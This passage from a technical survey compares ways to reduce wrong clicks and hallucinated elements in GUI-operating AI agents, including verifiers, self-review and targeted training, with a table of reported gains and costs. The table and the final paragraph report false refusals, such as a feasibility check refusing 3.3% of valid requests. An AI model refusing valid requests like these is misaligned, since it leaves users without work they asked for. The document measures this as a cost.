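A system can also treat the model's first answer as a proposal. GUI-Actor uses a separate verifier to compare several candidate regions. In *Measure Twice, Click Once*, Wang, Li and colleagues train a critic alongside the model that proposes clicks, because a fixed rule such as picking the largest cluster of proposals helps little when the proposals are scattered.

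*AdaGround* (2026) describes a system in which the same model makes every decision, including whether the element exists. If the model rejects a location, the program draws a red cross there and prompts the model again. The cross shows the model which location to avoid, information it wouldn't get if the program only sampled another answer. But this helps only if the model rejects the wrong location, and an agent that clicks the "Drafts" folder because of a matching word may approve that click for the same reason.

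An example in *LookAgain* shows that the result of a review depends on the model doing it. Two models had to find a button with four small blocks in a file window, and each then reviewed its own box drawn on the screenshot. Qwen3-VL-8B accepted its first box. Gemini 3.1 Pro had drawn its first box in almost the same place, but identified this as the list-view button and moved the box one button to the left. The two models ended on different buttons, so at least one must have approved a wrong answer.

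The wording of a check matters too. The first prompt in the *T2T Technical Report* lets the model answer that the target isn't present, but tells it to prefer a best guess if there is a plausible match. A later, stricter pass explicitly allows for absence, and another model examines uncertain answers on a crop. The lenient first prompt suits a system that turns video tutorials into training data, because the target of a recorded click is usually on the screen. It suits a live agent less well. If the target is "Download invoice" and the screen shows only "Download receipt", the model may be confident in the wrong match and never trigger the check for uncertain answers.

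### Gains and costs compared

The reported changes use different tests, so their sizes don't rank the remedies.

| Remedy | Main error it targets | Reported change | Models tested | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing elements first | Confusable and missing elements | +1.5 to +2.6 points on GUI-HalluBench | GPT-4o, Claude Computer Use and two open 8B models | A long list before every click |
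| Separate feasibility question | Missing elements | Refusals on OSWorld-G from 38.9% to 68.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | An extra query, and refusal of 3.3% of valid requests |
| Training on missing and confusable elements | Confusable and missing elements | +5.9 and +7.0 points on GUI-HalluBench | InternVL3.5-8B, Qwen3-VL-8B | Training on 1.24 million examples |
| ConClick | Wrong-element clicks | +11.3 points on ScreenSpot-Pro | Qwen3-VL-8B | Training on 4,292 pairs |
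| HalluClear | Avoidable errors in general | Hallucination rate down 19.5 to 33.2 points, with Gemini as judge | Three open 7B models | Training on 9,000 examples, and longer answers |
| Attention Cycle-Consistency | Poorly directed attention | −0.9 to +3.0 points on three benchmarks | GUI-Actor and GUI-AIMA, 2B and 3B | Extra computation in training only |
| Choosing between marked elements | Near misses and stray clicks | GPT-5 from 30% to 87% with two candidates | GPT-5 and three others | A detector, which limits accuracy |

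Cropping and combining several views mainly help with small targets. Training a model to state its confidence helps software decide which clicks to block.

Of the remedies in the table, only the feasibility question has a published rate of false refusals. For the fine-tuned models on GUI-HalluBench, the score for locating confusable targets gives only an upper limit on that rate. Qwen3-VL-8B missed 30.9% of those targets on English screens, and none, some or all of those misses could have been refusals.
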